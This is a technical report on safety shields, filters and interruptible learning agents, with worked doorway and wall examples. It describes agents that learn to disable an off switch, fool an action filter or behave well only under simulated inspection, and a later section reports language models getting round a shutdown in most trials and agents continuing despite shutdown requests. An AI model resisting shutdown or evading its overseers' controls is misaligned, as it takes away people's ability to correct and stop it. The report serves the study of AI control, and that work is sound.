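# Safety constraints that act only when triggered, and planners that do not anticipate them

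## What it means for a constraint to act only when triggered

A trigger-time constraint is a safety rule that changes or blocks an action only once a stated condition holds. It sits outside the planner, the part of the system that chooses actions to carry out the task. For example, automatic emergency braking lets the driver steer and accelerate freely until a crash is close, then applies the brakes. Engineers put similar rules around robots, drones, self-driving cars and, more recently, software agents that run on language models. The design is popular partly because one team can build the planner while another builds and checks the rule.

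This division can cause problems if the planner does not anticipate the rule. The planner may head for situations that trigger the rule, lose time at each one, and in bad cases end up where the rule can no longer help. The alternative is an internalized constraint, which is part of the planner's objective, training or predictions and so affects choices made long before any danger arises. Comparing the two designs requires a precise account of how later events should affect present choices, usually a Markov decision process.

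### Markov decision processes and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop in which, at each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, the agent receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. A fixed function p gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

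A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can reduce the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0, the agent aims only for a high next reward, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which for an agent that always picks the best action reads

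v(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and rewards r. The worth of a state thus depends on the worth of the states that can follow it, and each of those depends on its own successors. Bad prospects travel backward along this chain. In a textbook example, a robot collects empty cans on a rechargeable battery. While the battery lasts, searching yields the same number of cans at high charge as at low charge. High charge is still worth more, because a search begun at low charge can leave the robot stranded, at a penalty of 3. An agent that has the right values need not look ahead at all when it acts, since the future is already in the numbers it compares.

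### Two places to put a constraint

In an ordinary MDP, the system executes whatever action the policy picks. A trigger-time constraint can make the executed action differ from the one the policy proposed, and any event in which this happens is an override. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the MDP with a function that determines which action the system executes.

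*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), a paper on robots that move among people, gives the standard form of such a rule. If the proposed action cannot take the system out of its safe set, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback policy acts. The safe set contains the states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely, and in *SHARP* it must be able to do so whatever the human does. A component that applies such a rule is called a shield, and is usually computed from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. Control engineers use the term safety filter for a component that does the same job for continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle, and that may adjust a command slightly where a shield would replace it. A runtime monitor checks execution against a rule and raises an alarm, blocks the action or hands over control.

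Internalized constraints come in more varieties. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists three common ones from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy improves by trial and error. They are a penalty in the reward for each violation, a limit on the expected total safety cost (the constrained MDP), and ending a training episode as soon as a violation occurs. All three change what the policy learns to prefer. They need no separate component at run time, but they cannot physically stop a bad action.

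A constraint can also affect choices through the planner's predictions. Hu and colleagues keep the shield in place and also include it in the planner's model of what will happen, so the planner accounts for the consequences of being overridden. The same rule is then a trigger-time constraint in execution and an internalized one in planning. The two terms describe how a constraint affects a choice, and a designer can use both methods at once.

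### A robot and a doorway

For example, a robot has to reach a goal worth 10. The short route, through a doorway, costs 2, and the long route costs 4. With probability 0.5, a person is standing in the doorway. If so, a safety rule turns the robot back, and retreating and taking the other way round adds a cost of 8. The robot always reaches the goal, and there is no discounting.

A planner that doesn't account for the rule compares 10 − 2 = 8 with 10 − 4 = 6 and takes the short route. It gets 8 half the time and 10 − 2 − 8 = 0 the other half, so its true expected return is 4. A planner that accounts for the override compares 4 with 6, takes the long route and gets 6.

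The Bellman equation shows where the unaware planner goes wrong. Being at a clear doorway is worth 10, the value of the goal beyond it, while being at an occupied one is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Setting out on the short route is therefore worth −2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The unaware planner values both doorway states at 10 because in its model the action "go through" always gets the robot through. The rest of its arithmetic is correct, and it plans all the way to the goal, so it is not myopic in Sutton and Barto's sense. But its wrong value for the occupied doorway, a state the robot has not reached yet, passes back through the recursion and makes it choose the wrong first move. Choosing a plan without accounting for the overrides it will meet is an anticipation failure.

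The loss depends on how often the doorway is blocked. If the person is there with probability p, the short route is worth 8 − 8p, which equals the long route's 6 at p = 0.25. That threshold is the 2 that the long route loses relative to an unblocked short route, divided by the 8 that an override loses.

| Chance of a person in the doorway | True return, short route | Return, long route | Loss from not anticipating |
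|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When p is below the threshold, not knowing about the rule doesn't worsen the planner's choice of route. At p = 0.1, the unaware planner expects 8 and gets an average of 7.2, but it still picks the better route. A fully aware planner would take the same route and also trigger the rule on one trip in ten. Overrides alone are therefore weak evidence of bad planning. Planning is bad if a better plan was available that avoided them.

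### Foresight, knowledge and exposure

Discussions of such systems often conflate three questions: whether the rule depends on predicted future states, whether the planner has information about the rule, and whether the planner's training ever included the rule's effects. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Many rules look ahead, some very far. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines an action as safe only if the agent can go on avoiding unsafe states afterwards, whatever the environment does. A shield may therefore block an action whose bad consequence is many steps away. In the article's running example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in gusty wind, and its shield rules out map cells from which the wind could force a crash two or three moves later. Other rules check little more than the present moment. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and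 colleagues (2026) complain that existing runtime monitors for language-model agents mostly detect a violation when it is imminent or has already happened.

Giving the shield more foresight does not improve the choice of route. Both routes are safe at the robot's starting point, because the robot can always turn back at the door. Even a shield that searched a thousand steps ahead would therefore let the robot set off on the short route, and the planner would still collect 4. The search determines which actions the shield permits, but it does not compare the efficiency of the permitted plans.

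A planner can include safety terms without modeling the shield. Hu and colleagues compare three planners for a car that wants to overtake a vehicle with a distracted driver. The first has no safety terms and relies entirely on the shield. The second, which they call "safety-aware but shielding-agnostic", penalizes getting close to the other vehicle but has no model of the shield. Their own planner predicts when the shield would take over and how much performance would be lost. The second planner's distance penalty only roughly approximates that loss, so it may keep the car back when overtaking would have been fine, or fail to keep it back when the shield is about to brake.

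Exposure in training is different again, because a learner can absorb the effects of a rule it has no representation of. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a safety filter belongs to the environment, as a wall does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define a filtered MDP, which is the original problem with every proposed action passed through the filter before it takes effect. The next state and the reward therefore both follow from the executed action. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal in the filtered MDP, and then runs with the same filter, does as well as the best safe policy could. The proof requires that the filter intervene only when it must, but the policy needs no information about the filter.

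The doorway example makes this plausible. Suppose a learner tries both routes a few hundred times with the rule switched on. The short route averages about 4 and the long one 6, so the learner comes to prefer the long one. It learns this from how its trips turned out, without any concept of a rule. Wu and colleagues rely on the same mechanism when they train robots for a competitive game with the filter in place, so that the policy adapts to the filtered game without an explicit model of the filter.

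This also helps reconcile two claims by Oh and colleagues. They report that, in earlier control studies, a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, so that the system "chatters" between proposal and override. Yet their own policies are also unaware of the filter and are optimal in the limit. The most likely explanation is that a policy trained with the filter experiences the effects of overrides during training, while a controller designed separately and fitted with a filter afterwards does not. However, Langlois and Everitt show that some learning algorithms ignore overrides completely even when trained with them. Hu and colleagues' planner, by contrast, accounts for the shield using a model it consults while driving, without any training under the shield.

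### A costly detour, or no way out

An anticipation failure can do harm in two ways, and the remedies differ. In the doorway example so far, the rule fires in time and nobody gets hurt, but the robot has walked into a wasteful detour. This harm can occur even when the rule is flawless. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a common type of safety filter that, at each instant, makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system in its safe set. A command that passes now can lead to states where the filter must make larger or repeated corrections later, so the total correction may be far larger than necessary.

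Their remedy leaves the planner unchanged and gives the filter an estimate of future corrections, so that it sometimes corrects a command that is still safe. In simulated flights around two obstacles, this roughly halved the total amount of correction, averaged over 100 starting conditions, and the safety constraints were satisfied throughout. Safety therefore did not require much of the correction made by the ordinary filter. The test used one simulated environment with a fixed and fairly simple controller, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to other systems.

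The other harm is that the rule fires when no safe action is left. Suppose the robot comes down a narrow corridor at 2 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and can detect a person in the doorway only from half a metre away. It needs 2 metres to stop. The rule triggers as designed and the robot brakes, but it still reaches the doorway at about 1.7 metres per second. Roboticists call this situation an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it for aircraft as a state from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually ends in a forbidden state. The robot could have avoided the collision by slowing to 1 metre per second further up the corridor, before the rule triggered.

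If a collision carries a penalty of 100 in place of the 8 for turning back, the short route is worth 8 − 100p. That is −42 when the doorway is occupied half the time, and the long route is better whenever p exceeds 0.02. Modelling the rule is of limited use to a planner that does not also model when the rule fails. A planner that assumes the rule always works, with a penalty of 8, will take the short route whenever p is below 0.25. At p = 0.1 it calculates a value of 7.2 for that route, but the actual value is −2.

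The same thing happens without moving machinery. Wang and colleagues describe a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It puts water on to boil and then accepts an errand elsewhere, which doesn't violate the constraint at first. But if after eight minutes the agent is four minutes' walk away and cannot switch the stove off remotely, a violation is already certain, and a check at ten minutes can only detect it.

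Building foresight into the rule does help against this second harm. A shield with a correct model of the corridor would hold the robot to 1 metre per second before the blind spot, since any faster approach could end in a state with no way out. The robot would lose a little time and stop safely. This protection depends on the model being correct. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield gives no protection against a state that its model wrongly treats as harmless, and recommends a prepared fallback, such as braking or landing, for a system that still ends up outside the safe region.

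Moving the trigger earlier or later exchanges one problem for another. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a conservative filter overrides a competent policy early and often, which erodes its performance, while a permissive one lets an unreliable policy run up to the edge of the safe set, where abrupt fallback maneuvers are disruptive. A planner that foresees the override can avoid some of both problems by staying away from the edge when doing so sacrifices little performance.

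### Names for the problem

The literature has no single name for this. "Shielding-agnostic", from Hu and colleagues, describes the planner. "Myopic" usually describes the filter. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, called standard filters "myopically optimal at each time instant", and Autenrieb and colleagues use the word in the same way. "Reactive", as Wang and colleagues use it, describes a rule that triggers late. Because these terms describe different problems, one fix may not solve them all. For example, a filter that is no longer myopic may still be used with a planner that does not account for it.

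Designers also sometimes want a planner that is unaware of the constraint. Langlois and Everitt point out that if a supervisor overrides an agent during training but not afterwards, the agent should not learn to rely on those overrides. They add that an agent that takes account of overrides may learn to get round them, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch.

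## Theory: when a learning agent ignores an override and when it plans around it

Some learning algorithms ignore overrides even when trained with them, because of how they keep records. Langlois and Everitt worked out which of four common algorithms do this.

### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt's modified-action MDP consists of an ordinary MDP and a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is the probability with which the policy picks a. A rule that forbids some actions sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. It covers accidental changes too, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out certain commands.

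In the doorway example, P_A replaces "go through" with "turn back" when a person is in the doorway, and otherwise changes nothing. If the person is there half the time, the best policy under this rule takes the long route, while the best policy for the underlying MDP, which has no rule, takes the short route.

### Four learning rules

Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry of the table a little way towards a target:

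Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ target − Q(s, a) ].

Here α is the learning rate and a is the action that the system executed. The algorithms differ in the target, which combines the reward r with a value for the next state s′:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the policy, even if the system then executes something else.
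- Empirical Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the system executes in the next state.

Sarsa is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Without overrides, its two versions are the same algorithm. Evolution strategies, the fourth method, don't use a table. They try variations of the policy π, measure the total reward each collects with the overrides in force, and move towards the variations that collect more. Their objective is to maximize E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ | π].

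Suppose the rule very occasionally fails to fire at the doorway, and the person then steps aside. The robot has therefore carried out "go through" at an occupied doorway a few times, and that action has a value of 10 in the table. "Turn back" still has a value of 2.

Q-learning values the occupied doorway at the larger number, 10. Each override adds another record of "turn back" and its penalty of 8, but does not change the entry for "go through". The short route therefore keeps its value of −2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and the robot keeps choosing it however long it trains. An executed action has the same consequences whether the robot or the rule chose it, and the maximum over a′ does not depend on the rule. The rule changes only how often each entry is updated, so Q-learning still solves the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP without overrides.

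Virtual Sarsa reaches the same result in a different way. Its policy selects "go through" at the occupied doorway, so the target contains 10 even though the robot is about to turn back. As the policy settles on the highest-valued action in each state, the targets approach those of Q-learning.

With empirical Sarsa, the next executed action at an occupied doorway is nearly always "turn back", so the occupied doorway contributes about 2. The short route then has a value of about 4, and the robot takes the long one. But if it finds itself at an occupied doorway, it compares 10 for going through with 2 for turning back, and proposes to go through. Its values account for later overrides, but it still chooses its current action as if the system will execute whatever it picks.

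Evolution strategies compare average totals of 4 and 6 and also choose the long route. They also account for the present override. Suppose the rule makes an emergency stop that lowers the total by 1 more than turning back voluntarily. A policy that turns back by itself collects more than one that waits for the rule, so evolution strategies favour it. Empirical Sarsa would keep proposing to go through and losing the extra 1 at each stop.

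Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the underlying MDP, provided that the system keeps executing every action in every state and, for virtual Sarsa, that exploration gradually stops. Their result for empirical Sarsa is weaker, because a stable solution may not exist. They construct a rule that fires only if the policy picks a particular action with certainty. That action has the highest value when the policy picks it with probability less than one, but a low value when the policy always picks it, because the rule then fires. No policy therefore always picks the action with the highest value under that policy.

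### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In both, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch world, the shortest path crosses a tile where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays put and loses a point per step until the episode ends, for a total of −100. On a slightly longer path, the agent can step on a button that disables the interruption. In the whisky world, a flask stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns 5 points, but random moves then replace 90% of the agent's choices. Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid to make learning easier and biased the random moves away from the goal so that drinking remained a serious mistake.

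| Algorithm | Counts later overrides | Counts the present override | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The main text of the paper reports 15 training runs and 100 million steps, while its appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million steps each. According to the appendix, each algorithm's final policies behaved the same way in every run. Virtual Sarsa was least stable in the off-switch world, where individual runs fluctuated between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used there.

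No algorithm did what a designer would want in both worlds. The supervisor's stop and the drunken stumbling are mathematically the same, since each is a difference between the chosen action and the executed one, and each algorithm treats them alike. In a third test, where a supervisor first checks the policy in a simulation, evolution strategies learned to behave well only in the simulation, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa misbehaved openly and triggered the override.

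Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy algorithms plan around them. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns about the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

### Which action the learner records

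The whisky result depends on which action the programmer credits with the outcome, a choice they might make without much thought. Suppose the agent chooses "right" but stumbles left. In the experiments, the outcome was credited to "left" in the table. If the programmer instead credited it to "right", the proposed action, the stumbling would become part of how the world responds to a proposal. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would then learn to avoid the whisky.

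The same change, which gives Q-learning on the filtered MDP, also fixes the doorway example. Each time the rule turns the robot back, the table now records a loss of 8 for proposing "go through" at an occupied doorway. The entry falls from 10 to 2, and so does the maximum over the two actions. The value of the short route drops to 4, so the robot takes the long one.

A Q-learner learns to anticipate the override if it records the proposed action, but not if it records the executed action. Empirical Sarsa is different because overrides also affect its table through the value of the next state. Recording proposed actions works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. If a supervisor judges the policy by its behaviour in other states, the same proposal in the same state can have different consequences, which a single table entry cannot represent.

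Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, in the off-switch world and found that it was indifferent to interruptions, as the theory predicts. But this held only if Rainbow updated on the executed action, and they had to change their implementation to make it do so. Other training programs probably also store the action the policy produced instead of the one executed. If so, an engineer who adds a shield between policy and simulator will often unintentionally get a learner that anticipates the shield.

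### Actions that a strict shield never allows

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa require the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Occasional random exploration normally ensures this, but Langlois and Everitt warn that it may not under overrides, because exploratory actions are overridden too. A strict shield never lets a blocked action through, so a learner that records executed actions never updates its initial value estimate for the blocked action.

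At the doorway, let the initial guess for going through an occupied doorway be q. Q-learning then values that state at whichever is larger, q or 2, and the short route at

−2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × max(q, 2).

With q = 0 this value is 4, and the robot takes the long route. With q = 20 it is 13, and the robot always takes the short route. The switch happens at q = 6. Under a strict shield, a Q-learner's apparent foresight can therefore depend on an arbitrary number chosen before training. Optimistic initial values, which are often used to encourage exploration, would make the robot take the short route, where the rule triggers.

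A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so it estimates the blocked action's value from similar situations. A robot that has passed through thousands of clear doorways would probably assign a value close to 10 to an occupied one, and would again fail to anticipate the override.

The strict shield also keeps the agent from learning about the danger itself. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 100 for a collision and going through an occupied doorway always causes one. A Q-learner that experienced a few collisions would value "go through" at −90 and the occupied doorway at 2, and would choose the long route even with no rule in place. The strict shield prevents every collision, as intended, so the Q-learner never learns these values.

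Recording the proposed action solves the problem, because every proposal then has an outcome to learn from. The designer can also limit the maximum in Q-learning's target to actions the shield permits, which gives the occupied doorway its correct value of 2. The off-switch experiments did not test this case, because the agent got past the interruption tile half the time and so had plenty of experience of carrying on.

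### The case for an agent that does not anticipate

Ignoring overrides was originally a design goal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A robot that learns from these episodes has a reason to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important and never meant the shutdowns as feedback on it. A more capable agent might learn to disable the shutdown button.

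Orseau and Armstrong therefore want agents that learn to act as if they will never be interrupted again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with probability θ whenever the conditions for interrupting hold. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still comes to choose the actions that would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa does not, and they fix Sarsa with a change that Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa.

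The proof that Sarsa fails uses a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.9 and stay there, which is worth 1.8 in the long run. It can also take a reward of 1 and move to state 2, where it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth nothing. Moving to state 2 is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they occur at least half of the time. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives will therefore stay in state 1, whereas a safely interruptible agent must keep going to state 2 despite the lower return.

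This has the same structure as the doorway case. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to have what this report calls an anticipation failure. The property that stops the agent from resisting interruption also stops it from avoiding states where a constraint will fire. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which restates the modified-action MDP as a causal diagram, notes that ignoring how overrides work is in general suboptimal for the agent.

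Their guarantee also suits some constraints better than others. For the agent to keep exploring, θ has to stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 only gradually, for example as 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) places a similar condition on exploration in Q-learning. An operator who wants to stop a robot for maintenance can tolerate a stop command that sometimes fails early in training, but such failures are unacceptable in a rule that prevents collisions with people.

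Still, the worry about anticipation is well founded. Langlois and Everitt cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a related theorem proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem concerns an agent that chooses by working backward from what it expects to get later, including outcomes that others impose on it. Under a few further assumptions, this agent will reliably prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers what it would get by staying on.

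One of those assumptions is that the agent's reward depends only on what follows, not on whether it has tampered with the button. A designer can try to make this false by teaching the agent that disabling an interruption mechanism carries a negative reward, as Leike and colleagues suggest. In their off-switch world, an interruption turns a return of roughly 40 into −100 and happens half of the time, so the penalty would have to be about 70 points to offset the expected gain from disabling it. The penalty would cover the button, but not other ways around the supervisor that nobody had thought to penalize.

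Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm could behave correctly in both grid worlds if the designer chose, for each kind of override, whether to treat it as a modified action or as part of the environment. With Q-learning, the designer could do this by recording the proposed action when a collision shield steps in and the executed action when a human presses stop. The agent would then plan around the shield and disregard the human's stop. This seems the best reading of the theory for a system that has both, though the shield should be somewhere the agent can't tamper with it. It doesn't help with every human interruption. Orseau and Armstrong want a robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night to accept the stop and also prepare for it, and they say this may need a completely different solution.

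An agent that learns only to avoid overrides can fail at its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that have no task reward and learn from a human's emergency stops. The resulting policy looks ahead, because their analysis also rules out actions that trigger no stop themselves but lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. But in a simulated landing task where the supervisor stopped any fast descent near the ground, a learner that only avoided stops stayed away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues got it to land by also keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that had some knowledge of the task.

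### Deep networks and language models

The theorems apply to agents that learn finite tables of values. Leike and colleagues trained neural networks for a million steps each, and their results mostly agree with the theorems. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button that disables the interruption, while Rainbow, an off-policy method, did not. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a Sarsa update avoided it.

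Many deep Q-learning programs use multi-step returns, which add up the rewards of several executed steps before using the value estimate. Leike and colleagues turned them off because Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step returns. The three steps after the drink include random moves, so the reward lost through those moves directly affects the learning target. Multi-step returns, a standard way to speed up learning, can therefore make an agent that ignores overrides partly anticipate them.

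Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for training language models by reinforcement, fit the theory less well. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly, according to how well each action turned out. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favours actions the policy makes unlikely. The three table-based algorithms always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies exploited the override by mostly proposing the worst action and scored 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the two better actions and scored −0.54, the lowest result. It neither ignored the override nor adapted to it successfully, and Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to later work.

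Part of the difficulty is that an overridden action has no effect on the outcome. In policy-gradient methods, an intervention typically removes the learning signal at the step where it happens (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*). Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) remove the policy's signal on purpose in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They train a simulated drone to reach a destination through traffic while a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering. During a takeover, the drone's policy receives no learning signal for the actions it proposes, but the network that estimates future returns keeps learning from the executed flight.

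This arrangement resembles empirical Sarsa. Reward lost to a takeover can still count against the decisions before it, but the overridden proposal itself is not evaluated. In principle, the drone could therefore learn to avoid takeovers. The training could not show whether it would, because Conrad and colleagues drew the takeover times at random and no manoeuvre could prevent one.

Conrad and colleagues did find a problem that the table-based theory does not cover. The drone's policy has a memory that summarizes what it has seen, and this memory keeps updating while the supervisor steers. After the supervisor handed back control, the drone was more likely to collide, even though it had experienced takeovers throughout training. The researchers then gave the policy its own last proposal and a signal showing whether the supervisor had replaced it, and processed this information separately from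 the traffic data. The best design cut collisions after a takeover by 74% compared with the standard policy, and performed no worse when there was no takeover. For a policy with memory, an override can cause harm after it ends, so training with overrides may not be enough unless the policy can also tell when they occur.

Language-model agents differ more fundamentally, because they can learn of an override by reading about it. A language model may respond to a single sentence in its instructions, whereas a Q-learner needs many experiences before a rule can affect its choices. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction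 to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

These models anticipated an override and acted to prevent it, as empirical Sarsa does with the off switch, but the cause may be different. The models had instructions to finish the problems, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested when the prompt either explained how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown. This suggests that unclear or conflicting instructions explain much of the behaviour. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no harm.

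*ShutdownMod* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, in six scenarios that resemble real interruptions. Agents that carried on gave reasons such as the priority of the task and doubts about whether the request was properly authorized. Both experiments test models that are already trained, and neither varies whether training recorded the proposed or the executed action. That choice determines whether a Q-learner ignores an override or plans around it, but the experiments do not show whether it has any comparable effect on a language model.

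## Theory: what shields and safety filters guarantee, and what they cost an unaware planner

As the corridor example showed, an action can break no rule now and still make failure unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A shield therefore needs a list, for every state, of the actions that leave some way of staying safe. Designers who have a model of the environment can compute this list in advance by working backward from failure, much as the Bellman equation computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

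### How to compute a shield

Start with all the states that are not failures. Delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. These deletions may leave other states without a safe action, so repeat the step until a round deletes nothing. If W₀ is the starting set, each round computes

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wₖ }.

With finitely many states, the process has to end. What remains is the largest safe set, which game theorists call the winning region.

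Suppose a robot is rolling toward a wall. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per move. On each move, the robot lowers its speed by 1, keeps it, or raises it by 1, then advances at the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is greater than the number of free cells ahead.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
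| 0 or 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Deleted in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 2 | Safe |

Round 1 deletes the three states in which the robot crashes on the next move even if it brakes. With two free cells and a speed of 3, the robot can survive the next move by braking to 2, but it then has no free cells and a speed of 2, a state that round 1 deleted. Round 2 therefore deletes the state with two free cells and a speed of 3, and round 3 deletes nothing.

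The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. With five free cells and a speed of 2, for example, it blocks acceleration because the robot would crash on the third move even if it braked as hard as it could after accelerating.

Each action in this example has a single outcome. When an action can have several, the computation assumes the worst one. In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it deletes a cell if wind could make every available move unsafe, however unlikely the gusts. Shields with a risk budget relax this worst-case rule.

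*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to learning agents. One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The shield's model omits heating costs, which the learner has to discover, so designers can compute the shield without knowing the best policy.

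Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the model, the action risks a violation whatever the learner does afterwards. A cruder model fits more environments, so a shield based on it may block actions that are safe in the real environment.

### Acting before or after the choice

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first, then replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Preemptive shields suit learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-posed shields work with almost any policy, including one that has finished training.

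The position of the shield affects what the learner can anticipate. A preemptive shield lists the safe actions before the learner chooses, so a Q-learner can correct its value for the occupied doorway by taking the maximum over only those actions.

When a post-posed shield rejects a proposed action, the programmer has to decide what reward to record for it. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a punishment or the same reward as the executed action. The robot should learn to take the long route either way, but neither option guarantees a policy that is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training. If rejected proposals get the same reward, an optimal policy can include unsafe ones, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. A punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't rule them out.

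*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends assigning the reward to the shield's action, so that each action is matched with its consequences. A Q-learner that does this must also exclude blocked actions when it takes the maximum over Q-values, because it never updates their initial values.

### Filters for continuous systems

Cars and drones have continuous positions and speeds, so designers cannot list every state. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, the main families of safety filters differ in how they assess safety.

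One approach keeps a backup controller ready, such as one that brakes to a stop. The filter simulates the proposed command followed by the backup. If the simulated vehicle reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods by the states in which each does not intervene. Switching takes time, so *Physical AI* requires enough warning to cover sensing and switching delays, and a rule for returning control without excessive switching.

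Reachability methods compute the largest safe set by solving a continuous counterpart of the Bellman equation. The solution is a function that is positive inside the safe set. The filter lets the planner act freely there and switches to a safety controller at the boundary. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. For larger systems, engineers can train a neural network to approximate the function, but they lose the formal guarantee.

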